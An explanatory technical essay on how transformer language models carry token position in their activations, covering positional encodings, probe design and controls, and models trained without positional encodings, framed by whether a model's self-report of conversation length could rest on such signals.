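# Token position in language model activations, and whether a model's self-reports could draw on it

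## Tokens, activations and the kinds of position

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece, or token, at a time. Nearly all of them today are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Word order affects meaning, so a transformer needs some way to compute with the positions of its tokens, and traces of those positions end up in the numbers inside the network.

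Suppose a user deep in a long chat asks a model how far along the conversation is, and the model outputs "about 6,000 tokens". Even if the figure is right, it could have come from several sources. The network's internal numbers may carry the position, and the answer may come from them. Or the model may have generated a figure that sounds plausible for a chat of this kind, or copied a count that some software had inserted into the text. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the internal numbers are and which quantity "position" refers to, because there are several and they behave quite differently.

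### How a transformer processes text

A token is often a whole word and often only part of one. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, including whole words such as "democracy", prefixes such as "re", and punctuation marks. So 6,000 tokens are not 6,000 words, and a person reading the chat can't easily count the tokens. A table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3, one of Meta's models), and all later computation is arithmetic on these vectors rather than on letters.

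The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's existing vector. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream, an idea from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector for one token at one layer. When people ask whether a model "has" some information, they usually mean whether these vectors carry it.

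After the last layer, the network converts the most recent token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating the process for each token of the reply.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. Attention uses learned matrices to compute three smaller vectors from each activation, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each available token, which gives one match score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the update is the weighted average of the values.

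Krishnamurthy works through a tiny case. Three tokens have the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each token's key and value are the same as its activation, and the third token's query is (2, 1). Its scores against the three tokens are then 2, 1 and 3. Softmax raises the number e to each score and divides by the total, which yields the weights 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The weighted average of the values is (0.910, 0.755), and that vector is what attention contributes at the third token. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant first, and run many of these computations side by side in each layer. Each one is an attention head, with matrices of its own.)

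Language models also restrict which tokens attention can use. The network is trained to predict the next token, and this training would be pointless if attention could read that token. The causal mask therefore sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so tokens 1 to 6,000 are the only part of the text that affects the activations at token 6,000.

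### Why order needs a signal of its own

Swapping the first two tokens in the earlier three-token example changes the third token's scores from 2, 1 and 3 to 1, 2 and 3. Each value keeps its weight, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the average is still (0.910, 0.755).

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves in general that, without positional information or a mask, reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. "Dog" would get the same vector in "dog ate man" as in "man ate dog". Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for adding information about order to the model.

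The causal mask breaks the symmetry. In the original order, the token (0, 1) was second and could attend to two tokens. After the swap it is first and can attend only to itself, so its update changes even though the third token's does not, and the next layer can use that difference. *Graphical einops* (2026) credits Tsai and colleagues with observing this theoretically in 2019 and Haviv and colleagues with confirming it experimentally in 2022. Most designers still add an explicit position signal.

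### What the positional encodings do

A positional encoding is any signal built into a model to mark the order of tokens or the distance between them. The oldest approach adds a vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, a different vector for each position. Vaswani and colleagues generated theirs from a formula. For position p and coordinate pair i, in a vector of length d, the two entries are

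sin(p / 10000^(2i/d)) and cos(p / 10000^(2i/d)).

Each pair behaves like a clock hand that advances by a fixed angle per token. The fastest hand goes round once in about 6 tokens and the slowest once in about 63,000, and together the hands give every position its own pattern. Alternatively, the model can learn the vectors, as GPT-3 did, by storing one per position in a table that training adjusts along with its other parameters. Vaswani and colleagues tried both methods and found nearly identical results. They chose the formula because they hoped it would work on texts longer than any in training.

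Sinusoidal position vectors mostly didn't work well on texts longer than those seen in training. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) trained a model with these vectors on stretches of 512 tokens and tested it on longer ones. Its predictions improved for the first 20 extra tokens, held steady up to about 50 and then got worse. A learned table of position vectors fails more abruptly, since a table with 1,000 rows has no vector for token 1,001.

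With either kind of added vector, though, the index of token 6,000 is in the residual stream from the start, because the designers put it there. This doesn't determine what the later layers do with it.

Newer designs mostly leave the residual stream alone and put distance into the attention scores instead. T5, a Google model, adds a learned number to each score, looked up by the distance between the two tokens, and all distances past some threshold share one entry. Press and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, attention with linear biases, or ALiBi. It subtracts from each score the distance multiplied by a fixed slope:

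score = query · key − m × (distance in tokens).

The slope m differs between heads, and with eight heads it runs 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. For a token 100 places back, the steepest head subtracts 50 from the attention score, which leaves the token almost no weight after the softmax. The shallowest head subtracts about 0.4 and can still attend to it. The penalty is the same whether the two tokens are at positions 600 and 500 or 6,000 and 5,900. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, uses this method.

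The rotary encoding, RoPE, matters most in practice. In *RoFormer*, Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) split each query and key into pairs of coordinates, treat each pair as a vector in a plane, and rotate it before the dot product by an angle equal to the token's position times a constant θ. Each pair has its own θ, from one radian per token for the fastest down to roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian for the slowest. The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths and the angle between them. When a query at position 6,000 is rotated by 6,000θ and a key at position 5,990 by 5,990θ, the angle between them changes by 10θ, as it would for positions 110 and 100. In the paper's notation, the rotation matrices satisfy R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(n − m), so position affects the dot product only through the distance between the two tokens.

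RoPE and ALiBi change the queries, keys or scores but not the values, which are what attention adds up and passes on. Press and colleagues conclude that the output of each layer therefore contains no explicit position information. This bears directly on the question about the 6,000 tokens, because a token's activation would carry no information about its index if position had no other way in. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identify two routes by which absolute position gets into the attention patterns of RoPE models. One is the total that the softmax divides by, which gains a term with every further token. They also call RoPE the dominant choice in open-source language models, so their finding applies to many of those models.

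Finally, a designer can leave out the positional signal. *AdaRoPE* (2026) points out that RoPE with every θ set to zero rotates nothing, so it is equivalent to no positional encoding (NoPE), and that setting only some of them to zero gives a version between the two. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, note that without positional encoding, models that lack a causal mask, such as BERT, treat a text as a bag of words. Models with the mask can still handle sequences, and researchers can decode position from their activations.

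### What "position" can mean

An encoding supplies an index or a distance, which may not be what a user wants to know. For example, the model from the opening might have an input of 6,000 tokens and a context window, the most text it can process at once, of 200,000 tokens. The first 1,500 tokens are a system prompt (the developer's instructions) and tool definitions. The model's current reply began at token 5,701, so token 6,000 is the 300th token of the reply.

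| Quantity | Value at token 6,000 | What determines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute index | 6,000 | the text so far |
| Distance to another token, say number 5,000 | 1,000 | the text so far |
| Count since the end of the system prompt and tools | 4,500 | the text so far, and where that boundary lies |
| Count since the reply began | 300 | the text so far, and where that boundary lies |
| Share of the context window used | 3% | the text so far and the window size |
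| Fraction of the reply completed | 50% if the reply ends at token 6,300, 25% if it ends at 6,900 | tokens that don't exist yet |
| Tokens left in the reply | 300 or 900, in the same two cases | tokens that don't exist yet |

The index and the distances are the easy cases. The text fixes them completely, and anyone with the same text and the same tokenizer gets the same numbers. They also convert into each other: the distance from token 6,000 to the first token is 5,999, so a distance to the right token is as good as an index. (Some papers number the first token 0 instead of 1, and many models put a special beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, in front of everything, so published indices can differ by one or two for the same word.)

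A count since a boundary, such as the start of the reply, the last line break or the last full stop, is still a fact about the text, but no position encoding supplies it directly. The network has to find the boundary and then compute the distance to it or keep a running count.

A model could read its own index perfectly and still be wrong to say that it is "6,000 tokens into the conversation". If the two parties have written only 4,500 of those tokens, a user who wants to know how much they have written should hear 4,500, and 6,000 is too high by a third. The gap can be much larger. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, explains that chat interfaces can drop the oldest messages on a rolling basis, and that a feature called compaction replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. If software has cut the first 44,000 tokens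 from a chat of 50,000, the newest token has index 6,000. That index is accurate for the input but far too low for the chat. Reading activations more accurately would not recover the missing 44,000, although a summary might mention that they existed.

The share of the window used raises a different problem, because the window size depends on the deployment. Anthropic lists a window of 1 million tokens for its newer models and 200,000 for others, and the size can vary even for a single model. In June 2026, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1 million tokens on the company's own service and 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry. The same 6,000-token text would therefore use 0.6% of the window on Anthropic's service and 3% on Foundry. If the text and the weights are the same, so are the activations and anything the model computes from them, so an answer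 like "3%" would be right on one platform and wrong on the other. Training might give a model some idea of its usual window size, but the model couldn't determine from that which platform a particular request is running on.

Anthropic's software adds token counts to the input of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It puts the total window size in the system prompt and adds an update after each tool call, for example that the conversation has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and that 165,000 remain. No other Claude model receives these notices. A model that receives them can answer questions about its position by copying, so a correct answer is no evidence about whether its activations carry position. Tests for an internal sense of position have to rule out copying first.

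Some quantities, such as the number of tokens left, depend on the part of the reply that hasn't been written yet. When the software draws each token at random, the same text with the same activations can lead to a reply that stops at token 6,300 on one run and 6,900 on the next. At token 6,000, then, the number of tokens left isn't yet fixed, so the activation can carry only a forecast of it, though it might carry the index itself. Sometimes the forecast is easy, as when the user asked for ten items and the model has just finished the ninth. If the software always takes the most probable token instead, the text so far does determine where the reply ends, but the only sure way to find out is to generate the remaining tokens. A developer can also cap the length of a reply, and the text need not mention the cap. A model that outputs "I'm about halfway through this answer" is making a prediction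 about itself, and a probe that finds "tokens remaining" in its activations has found, at best, the basis for that prediction.

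## What it means to read position from an activation

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from another network's activations. Training changes only the probe's parameters, not the language model's, so any information the probe relies on was already in the activations. Researchers call the quantity decodable if the probe's predictions on new data beat a stated baseline. Position is convenient to probe for because nobody has to label the data by hand, since the right answer for the 300th token is 300.

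### Fitting and scoring a probe

Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, went about it in a typical way. They joined Wikipedia texts into 500 documents of 512 tokens each, ran a language model on every document, and saved the activation of each token at each layer. They labelled each activation with the token's index divided by 512. Then, one layer at a time, they took the activations from 400 of the documents, about 205,000 in all, and fitted a weight for each of the d coordinates of the activation, plus a constant b, so that

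predicted position = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

came as close to the labels as possible. (They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so makes the fit less sensitive to accidents in the training data.) They tested the probe on the other 100 documents.

A probe for token position has to be trained and tested on different documents. Tokens 299, 300 and 301 of one article tend to have similar activations because they belong to the same passage. If 299 and 301 are in the training set, the probe can get 300 right by matching it to that passage, which it can't do on a new document.

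The probe in this example outputs a number, but other probes choose from a fixed set of positions. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) gave their probe 1,024 possible outputs, one per position. A probe like this can work even if neighbouring positions have quite different activations, but it needs training examples for every position and cannot output 1,025. Exact accuracy would score a prediction of 501 for token 500 no better than a prediction of 3, so Haviv and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in tokens between the predicted and true positions.

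A probe's error in tokens is hard to interpret without knowing how well it could do by ignoring the activations. If every input has 512 tokens and the probe always answers 256, its average error is 128 tokens. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses this baseline. With 1,024 tokens, the baseline error doubles to 256. A probe with an average error of 60 tokens has therefore removed about half of the baseline error on 512-token inputs. On 100-token inputs, the same probe would do worse than always guessing 50, which is off by only 25 tokens on average.

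Lequeu and colleagues instead reported R², which compares a probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average position. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A high R² can still leave large errors. On 512 positions, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 148 tokens at an R² of 0, 47 at 0.90, and about 15 at 0.99. Correlation is an even weaker measure of accuracy, since a probe that always answered half the true index would have a perfect correlation of 1.

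### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. A nonlinear probe does more computation on the coordinates. Haviv and colleagues, for example, used a two-layer network with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It's easy to construct cases where a nonlinear probe does well but no linear probe beats guessing.

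Let the activation at position m be h = z/√m, where z is a vector of d independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. This form is close to what Chi and colleagues derived for the output of attention in an untrained network without positional encoding, where the mean is zero and the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

Take a linear probe with any weights w, so that its answer is w·h + b. Every coordinate of z averages to zero, so w·h averages to zero at position 10, at position 500 and everywhere else. Its covariance with position is therefore

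Cov(w·h, m) = E[(m − m̄) · E(w·h | m)] = E[(m − m̄) · 0] = 0,

where m̄ is the average position. At every position, the probe's answers scatter around the same number b. Scatter that averages to zero can't bring the answers closer to the truth on average, so the best choice is to set all the weights to zero and guess the middle. On 512-token inputs, no linear probe can get its expected error below 128 tokens.

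The squared length of the same vector is |h|² = |z|²/m. Since |z|² is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, it is close to d when d is large, so m ≈ d/|h|². With d = 768, the size in Chi and colleagues' simulations, |z|² typically differs from 768 by about 5%. The estimate of m is then off by about 5 tokens at position 100 and 25 at position 500, and by around 10 on average over a 512-token input. Position can therefore be estimated from the activation to within a few percent, but a linear probe can't recover any of this information. A ReLU network can, because two ReLU units together compute the absolute value of a weighted sum, which shrinks on average as m grows.

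(Rescaling every vector to the same length would erase position from this toy case for any probe. Transformers do something like this, called layer normalization, inside every layer. Chi and colleagues argue that some of the signal survives in their network because the residual stream also contains the token's input vector, whose size doesn't depend on m.)

A successful nonlinear probe shows that the activations contain position in some form. A successful linear probe shows more specifically that a single weighted sum is enough to extract it. This matters because the network also computes queries, keys and the input to each feed-forward neuron as weighted sums of an activation's coordinates. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that pick out position, being active only at the first few positions across very different kinds of text. If a linear probe fails, the model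 may still be able to use position, since its feed-forward layers are nonlinear and could in principle compute what a ReLU probe computes.

The two best-known sets of position probes, from Haviv and colleagues and from Chi and colleagues, are good evidence that activations contain position. Both sets were nonlinear, so we need other evidence to say that position is linearly readable.

### What linear probes have found

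The cleanest linear result comes from position vectors that have not yet been combined with any text. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) fitted a linear regression to predict each position from its learned vector in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On positions left out of the fit, the regression was off by 1.03 tokens on average, over a range of 512 positions. The average error was 6.06 tokens for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT, neither of which uses a causal mask. Nonlinear methods did worse than linear ones because they overfitted the 512 available examples, one per position. These results apply to the model's input, whereas an activation several layers later also contains what the network has computed about the text.

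Lequeu and colleagues probed activations in small six-layer models. In the model that adds a learned position vector to each token, a linear probe for position had an R² of 0.99 in the first two layers and 0.82 in the fifth. In the last layer it fell to 0.34 according to the paper's text, or 0.24 according to its table. In the model with RoPE, R² was between 0.06 and 0.32 depending on the layer. At 0.32, the typical error is still 122 tokens, compared with 148 for always guessing the mean position.

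This result seems to count against linear readability in RoPE models, but the models tested were encoders, which have no causal mask. Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders because a causal mask would have supplied position information by a second route. Chat models are decoders and have the mask, so we can infer little about them from this result.

Few studies report how accurately a linear probe can read the token index from a decoder's activations. Ruscio and colleagues found the linear direction that best predicts position in Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model with RoPE, and reported the effect of removing it, but not how accurately it predicts position. Others have probed an item's place in a list, which is a count of items that a model could represent without representing the token index. Nanda, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, trained a linear classifier on GPT-2 Small to tell which of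 seven random words a token belonged to. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) fits linear classifiers to an item's place in a list of 20, in models with RoPE and in one without positional encoding.

In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) report the nearest result for a RoPE decoder. They had Qwen2.5-7B write responses to 100 prompts that asked for between 128 and 512 words, then fitted a ridge regression to predict each response's length from the activation at its last token. The correlation was high from layer 2 onward. They gave no error in tokens, so we can't tell whether the predictions were typically off by 10 tokens or by 100.

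Each prompt requests a specific length, so the probe might have recovered the requested number instead of a count. Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the length from the first token of the response, when the request was already in the context. Its predictions barely correlated with the length in the early layers, and the correlation rose sharply only around layer 10. This makes it less likely that the early-layer results come from the request, and the signal in layer 2 at the last token probably built up as the response grew. Still, 100 examples are very few for an activation with thousands of coordinates, and response length is counted from the start of the reply, so it isn't quite the same as the token's index.

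### Whether the probe does the work itself

A flexible enough probe can learn a task from the training labels, in which case its success reflects the probe rather than the network. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe to predict those labels. The network can't have represented labels that were made up afterwards, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them. They called the gap between the probe's scores on the real task and the random labels selectivity.

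*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) probed arithmetic models at the equals sign for the digits of the coming answer. A probe with one hidden layer of 64 units found a signal that a linear probe did not, and the signal was gone by layer 3. The paper concluded that the larger probe was partly solving the arithmetic itself rather than reading the digits from the activation.

A simpler version of the control task is to shuffle the labels. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much is Left?* for a linear probe that predicts how many tokens remain in a response. Always guessing the median was off by 70.2 tokens, and probes trained on shuffled labels were off by 66.5 and 67.6 under two shuffling methods. The real probe was off by 34.5. For position, the shuffled control is especially easy to interpret if every text has the same length, because each text then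 has the same set of labels and a probe trained on shuffled ones should have an error near the 128-token baseline.

Merzouk and colleagues also argue that a single linear layer can't compute its target from weak features. I think this reply is too strong as a general defence of linear probes.

The probe takes in all the layers at once, which is about 135,000 coordinates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A weighted sum over that many coordinates can combine many faint clues. The test with shuffled labels rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show what the clues are.

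### Whether the probe reads content instead

Documents tend to open in typical ways, with titles, bylines or greetings, so a probe could learn to recognize an opening without any access to the position index. Clues like these can be quite predictive. When Merzouk and colleagues predicted response length from the end of the prompt, a regression on only the prompt's length and words achieved about half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess.

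Lequeu and colleagues found something similar within sentences. They built a model that keeps position and meaning in separate coordinates, then used probes on each set to predict how far through its sentence a token was. The position coordinates gave an R² of about 0.06 and the meaning coordinates up to 0.76. So a probe can place a token within its sentence fairly well without a stored position index, though the meaning coordinates aren't purely about words, since attention weights that depend on distance also feed into them.

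The direct control is to replace the text with random tokens, which have no typical openings. Ruscio and colleagues did this with a measure taken from attention scores instead of a probe. In Llama, after accounting for the distance between tokens, the tokens' absolute positions explained 1.2% of the variation in the scores on natural text and between 1.1% and 1.3% on random tokens, so the words contribute little or nothing to that signal. But random tokens are unlike anything in training, so if a probe fitted on ordinary text fails on them, the cause may be the strange input and not a missing position signal. Starting the texts at random points in the middle of documents is a milder way to break the link between content and index.

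Experimenters can also build the control into the task. *Shifting Mechanisms* uses prompts that assign objects to boxes and shuffles the objects between prompts, so an object's identity doesn't reveal its place in the list. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which studies place, time, pain and emotion, instead applies the same linear decoder to different representations of the same entities and compares the scores. For position, the equivalent would be to fit one probe on the activations and another on the bare token embeddings of a model that adds no position vectors. The second probe's score would show how well position can be predicted from the current token's identity alone.

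Testing on unseen texts catches some of these problems, but only if the new texts differ in kind. A probe fitted on encyclopedia articles will do well on other encyclopedia articles even if it relies entirely on how such articles begin. Varying the length also helps. If every input has 512 tokens, token 256 is always the halfway point, so the test can't distinguish a probe that reads a token's index from one that reads what fraction of the input has passed.

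Chi and colleagues' probe for position beat the baseline on a network with random weights, fed with random vectors, and it did better with more layers. For most quantities, this would be a bad sign, because an untrained network has learned nothing. For position, it shows that the architecture supplies the information by itself. A probe's success on a trained model is therefore no evidence that training taught the model to keep track of position, unless the probe does clearly better than it would on the same architecture with random weights.

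### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Belinkov's 2022 review, *Probing Classifiers*, notes that any probe shows what information can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the computation.

Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicts position in Llama-3.2-1B, and the position signal in the attention scores fell by 3%. Switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads, about a tenth of the total, lowered it by 17%. They concluded that the signal is spread over many directions. The comparison is uneven because 52 heads are a much larger part of the network than one direction. Removing a random direction would have been a fairer control. By their own estimate, only about 18% of the signal in this model comes through the activations,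 and the causal mask accounts for the rest. Removing the direction could therefore have lowered the signal by at most about 18%, so the 3% drop is a modest effect, about a sixth of what was possible.

Adding a direction is the opposite test. Merzouk and colleagues added their remaining-length direction to the activations during generation and changed how long the responses were. They point out that this shows the direction can control length, but not that the model uses it without intervention. They also did not test a random direction for comparison, so some of the effect might come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

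## Position in models trained without positional encodings

Position information that a probe finds in an ordinary transformer may come from the positional encoding or from the causal mask. Training a model with no positional encoding (NoPE) rules out the first source. In 2022 Haviv and colleagues trained several such language models, which they called NoPos, and looked for position in the activations. Most later work on the subject starts from their results.

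### Predicting text with no position signal

Their main models followed GPT-3's design at four sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,024-token stretches of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents. At each size, they trained one model with no positional encoding, one with learned position vectors, one with sinusoidal vectors and one with ALiBi's distance penalty.

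They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that it wasn't trained on. To compute it, take the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms over all N tokens, flip the sign and raise e to the result:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p ).

A model that always split its probability evenly among 13 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 13. Lower is better.

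| Parameters | No encoding | Learned | Sinusoidal | ALiBi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

At the largest size, perplexities of 13.10 without an encoding and 13.05 with a learned one correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 7.63% and 7.66% for the correct token. ALiBi reached 7.99%, so the model without an encoding does predict worse than one with a good distance-based encoding. The gap between the model without an encoding and ALiBi shrinks as models grow, from 11% of ALiBi's perplexity at 125 million parameters to 5% at 1.3 billion. It widens as the text gets longer, from 2% at 256 tokens to 7% at 2,048.

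A second set of models, with 247 million parameters, was trained on Wikipedia articles (the WikiText-103 dataset) and gave similar results, with perplexities of 20.97 without an encoding, 20.42 with a learned one and 19.71 with ALiBi. Runs of a comparable model that differed only in their random seed had varied by up to 0.9, so the gap between no encoding and a learned one could be noise. But the model without an encoding came last in every comparison, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Haviv and colleagues took this to mean that a built-in encoding helps a little.

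### Where position appears in the network

They trained a separate nonlinear probe on each of the 24 layers of the 1.3-billion-parameter models to test whether the NoPE model had made up for its lack of positional encodings. Each probe had one output for each of the 1,024 positions.

After the first layer of the NoPE model, the probe did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers it could read position, and from there on it did better than the probe on the ALiBi model. By the middle layers it was about as accurate as the probe on the model with learned position vectors, which had the index in its input. Position became harder to read in the final layers of all the models. Lequeu and colleagues saw a similar drop in the last layer of their encoders and attributed it at least partly to the training objective.

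The probe's failure at the first layer is a useful control because activations there still contain a lot of information about which word the token is. If certain words were enough to predict position, the probe should already have beaten the baseline at that layer. Later layers might still recognise the opening of a document from several words together.

The activations contain an estimate of the token's index. Its errors were small near the start of a text and grew toward the end. We'd expect this from a signal that depends on averaging over the preceding tokens, since one more token changes an average of ten far more than an average of five hundred.

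### Taking away the causal mask

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask is responsible, because it lets attention reach a different number of tokens at each position. If so, a model with neither the mask nor a positional encoding should fail. They tested this on a masked language model, which has no causal mask, so attention can go in either direction. "Masked" here means that the training software hides some tokens of a text and the network predicts them from the tokens on both sides.

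The model had the design of RoBERTa large and processed 128 tokens at a time. With learned position vectors its perplexity was 4.06, with sinusoidal ones 4.07 and with ALiBi 4.00. With no encoding it was 147.18. (These figures aren't comparable with the ones in the table, since filling a gap with text on both sides is easier than continuing a text.)

The size of the failure makes sense because most hidden tokens enter the network as the same placeholder. Without an order signal, the network has to make the same prediction for every placeholder in a text. The control also changed both the attention mask and the training task, and a lack of order information hurts performance on that task unusually badly. I still read the result as strong support for the attention mask's role, because a causal network without a positional encoding had no comparable collapse at any size.

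The failure also occurs in languages other than English. Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, trained masked models in seven languages, including Basque, Tamil and Turkish, some of which have quite free word order. No model without positional encodings got its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) below 6, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 400. The researchers acknowledge that their training settings may have favoured the models with encodings. The settings do seem partly responsible, since the English and Hebrew models with absolute encodings didn't converge either.

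### Whether the model uses its position

Haviv and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the position information in its activations. They picked a random token, between the 5th and the 512th, in each of 100 texts. They measured the model's loss on that token with the preceding text intact and again with the preceding tokens shuffled. Shuffling raised the average loss from about 4 to about 11. Guessing uniformly over the model's 267,000-word vocabulary would give a loss of 12.5, so the model did barely better than chance on the shuffled text. The researchers concluded that the model uses the positional information it acquires.

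The test shows that the model's predictions depend on word order, but it provides very little evidence about absolute position. If the chosen token is the 301st, 300 tokens precede it both before and after the shuffle, so the model makes its prediction from the same index. The shuffle changes which words are next to each other. A model that followed word order purely through relative position, by attending to the previous token or the one before that, would fail this test just as badly. Even a model that predicted from the latest token alone would do worse, because the shuffle usually puts a different word in that place. A test of absolute position would have to change the index signal and leave the words alone.

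Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *SWAN*. They trained a pure NoPE model on sequences of 1,024 tokens and ran it on longer ones. They then fitted several probes for the token index, each on activations from a different stretch of the text. The probes also predicted well outside their own stretches, which suggests that the signal changes smoothly with the index, but they all stopped working at token 1,024.

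The model's next-token predictions also got sharply worse beyond 1,024 tokens, and its attention changed. In the sixth layer, on texts of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the nearest tokens got the most weight, while on texts of 1,536 tokens the weight was roughly equal across the preceding 256. The tokens in these texts were in random order, so the pattern couldn't come from grammar. We would see these changes if the model computed with its position signal and the signal then broke. We might also see them if several parts of the network simply fail on lengths they never met in training. The predictions of a RoPE model collapsed past 1,024 tokens too.

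### Training without encodings since 2025

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, included a RoPE model, which Haviv and colleagues had not. They trained models of half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens, and the NoPE model did worse than the RoPE model throughout training. They used about 32 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly two for the largest models in the 2022 study, so the disadvantage doesn't seem to go away with longer training.

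Their explanation is that NoPE models are slow to learn positional habits. At the start of training the token vectors are all nearly alike, so attention spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens. Gelberg and colleagues prove that the training signal that would teach an attention head to favour, say, the current token is then very weak. RoPE makes scores depend on distance from the first step. An extreme case makes the difference plain. If a text consists of one token repeated, every average of its values is the same, whether it covers 5 tokens or 500. In a NoPE model the activations are therefore identical at every position, and no probe of any kind could read the index from them. (A different token at the front, such as BOS, breaks the tie.)

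They then tried removing the encoding late in training. A model that trained with RoPE on 14 billion tokens and without it on the last 2 billion matched the perplexity of the one that kept RoPE throughout. Removing RoPE also worked on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, after further training on 20 billion tokens, about 1% of the number in its original training. So transformers much larger than those of 2022 can run without positional encoding. Probing such a model before and after the removal would be a good way to learn how much of its index had come from the mask.

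Some small or specialised models are trained without positional encodings from the start. *NVIDIA Nemotron Parse 1.1* (2025) describes a system for reading text from document images whose decoder was trained without them and was about as accurate as versions that had them. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained eight-layer models on an artificial task, copying ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, and tested them at other delays. The NoPE model performed best at those delays and the RoPE model worst. This is evidence that a NoPE model can learn to compute distances, but it is not evidence about absolute position.

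Large models more often drop the encoding in only some layers. Command R7B, SmolLM3 and Llama 4 all have NoPE layers alongside RoPE layers. Often, the RoPE layers use sliding-window attention, where each token can attend only to roughly the last few hundred tokens, and the NoPE layers attend to the whole text.

These hybrids behave differently from pure NoPE models. Puvvada and colleagues ran their index probes on the NoPE layers of a hybrid and found little positional information anywhere in the text. Yet the hybrid's first layer was a NoPE layer that could attend to everything before it, so the mask gave it the same opportunity to pick up the index as in a pure NoPE model. They suggest that the NoPE layers don't need to track absolute position when other layers use RoPE. The weaker results from probing ALiBi models in 2022 fit that idea, since ALiBi also supplies distances directly. However,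 Puvvada and colleagues didn't report whether their probes were linear, and a more flexible probe might have found more.

A hybrid can lack a readable index and still represent distance. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, work through a simplified case in which attention weights are equal and the values at different tokens are unrelated. With a window of w tokens, the output at each token is an average of the last w values. Two outputs d tokens apart share w − d of those values, so their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) is

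1 − d/w, or 0 once d exceeds w.

For a window of 128 tokens, the similarity is 0.92 at a distance of 10 and 0.22 at a distance of 100, whether at token 1,000 or token 100,000. If attention instead averages over all the text so far, the similarity between tokens i and i − d is √((i − d + 1)/(i + 1)). At token 1,000, that gives 0.995 at a distance of 10 and 0.95 at a distance of 100, so the two distances are hard to tell apart.

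Only the second formula contains the index i. In the first, the similarity depends only on the distance. Measuring it requires two activations, so a probe that reads one activation at a time may not detect it. Dawes and colleagues tested the prediction on models of up to 350 million parameters. The similarity pattern was present before training and grew stronger with it, and the NoPE layers learned to give higher attention scores to nearby tokens.

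*Shifting Mechanisms* (September 2026) has the most careful comparison of RoPE models with hybrids. It uses three 665-million-parameter models trained the same way on 100 billion tokens. The first has RoPE and unrestricted attention in every layer. The second also has RoPE in every layer, but every second layer limits attention to a 128-token window. The third has the same windows but no positional encoding in the unrestricted layers, so the model labeled "NoPE" still uses RoPE in half of its layers.

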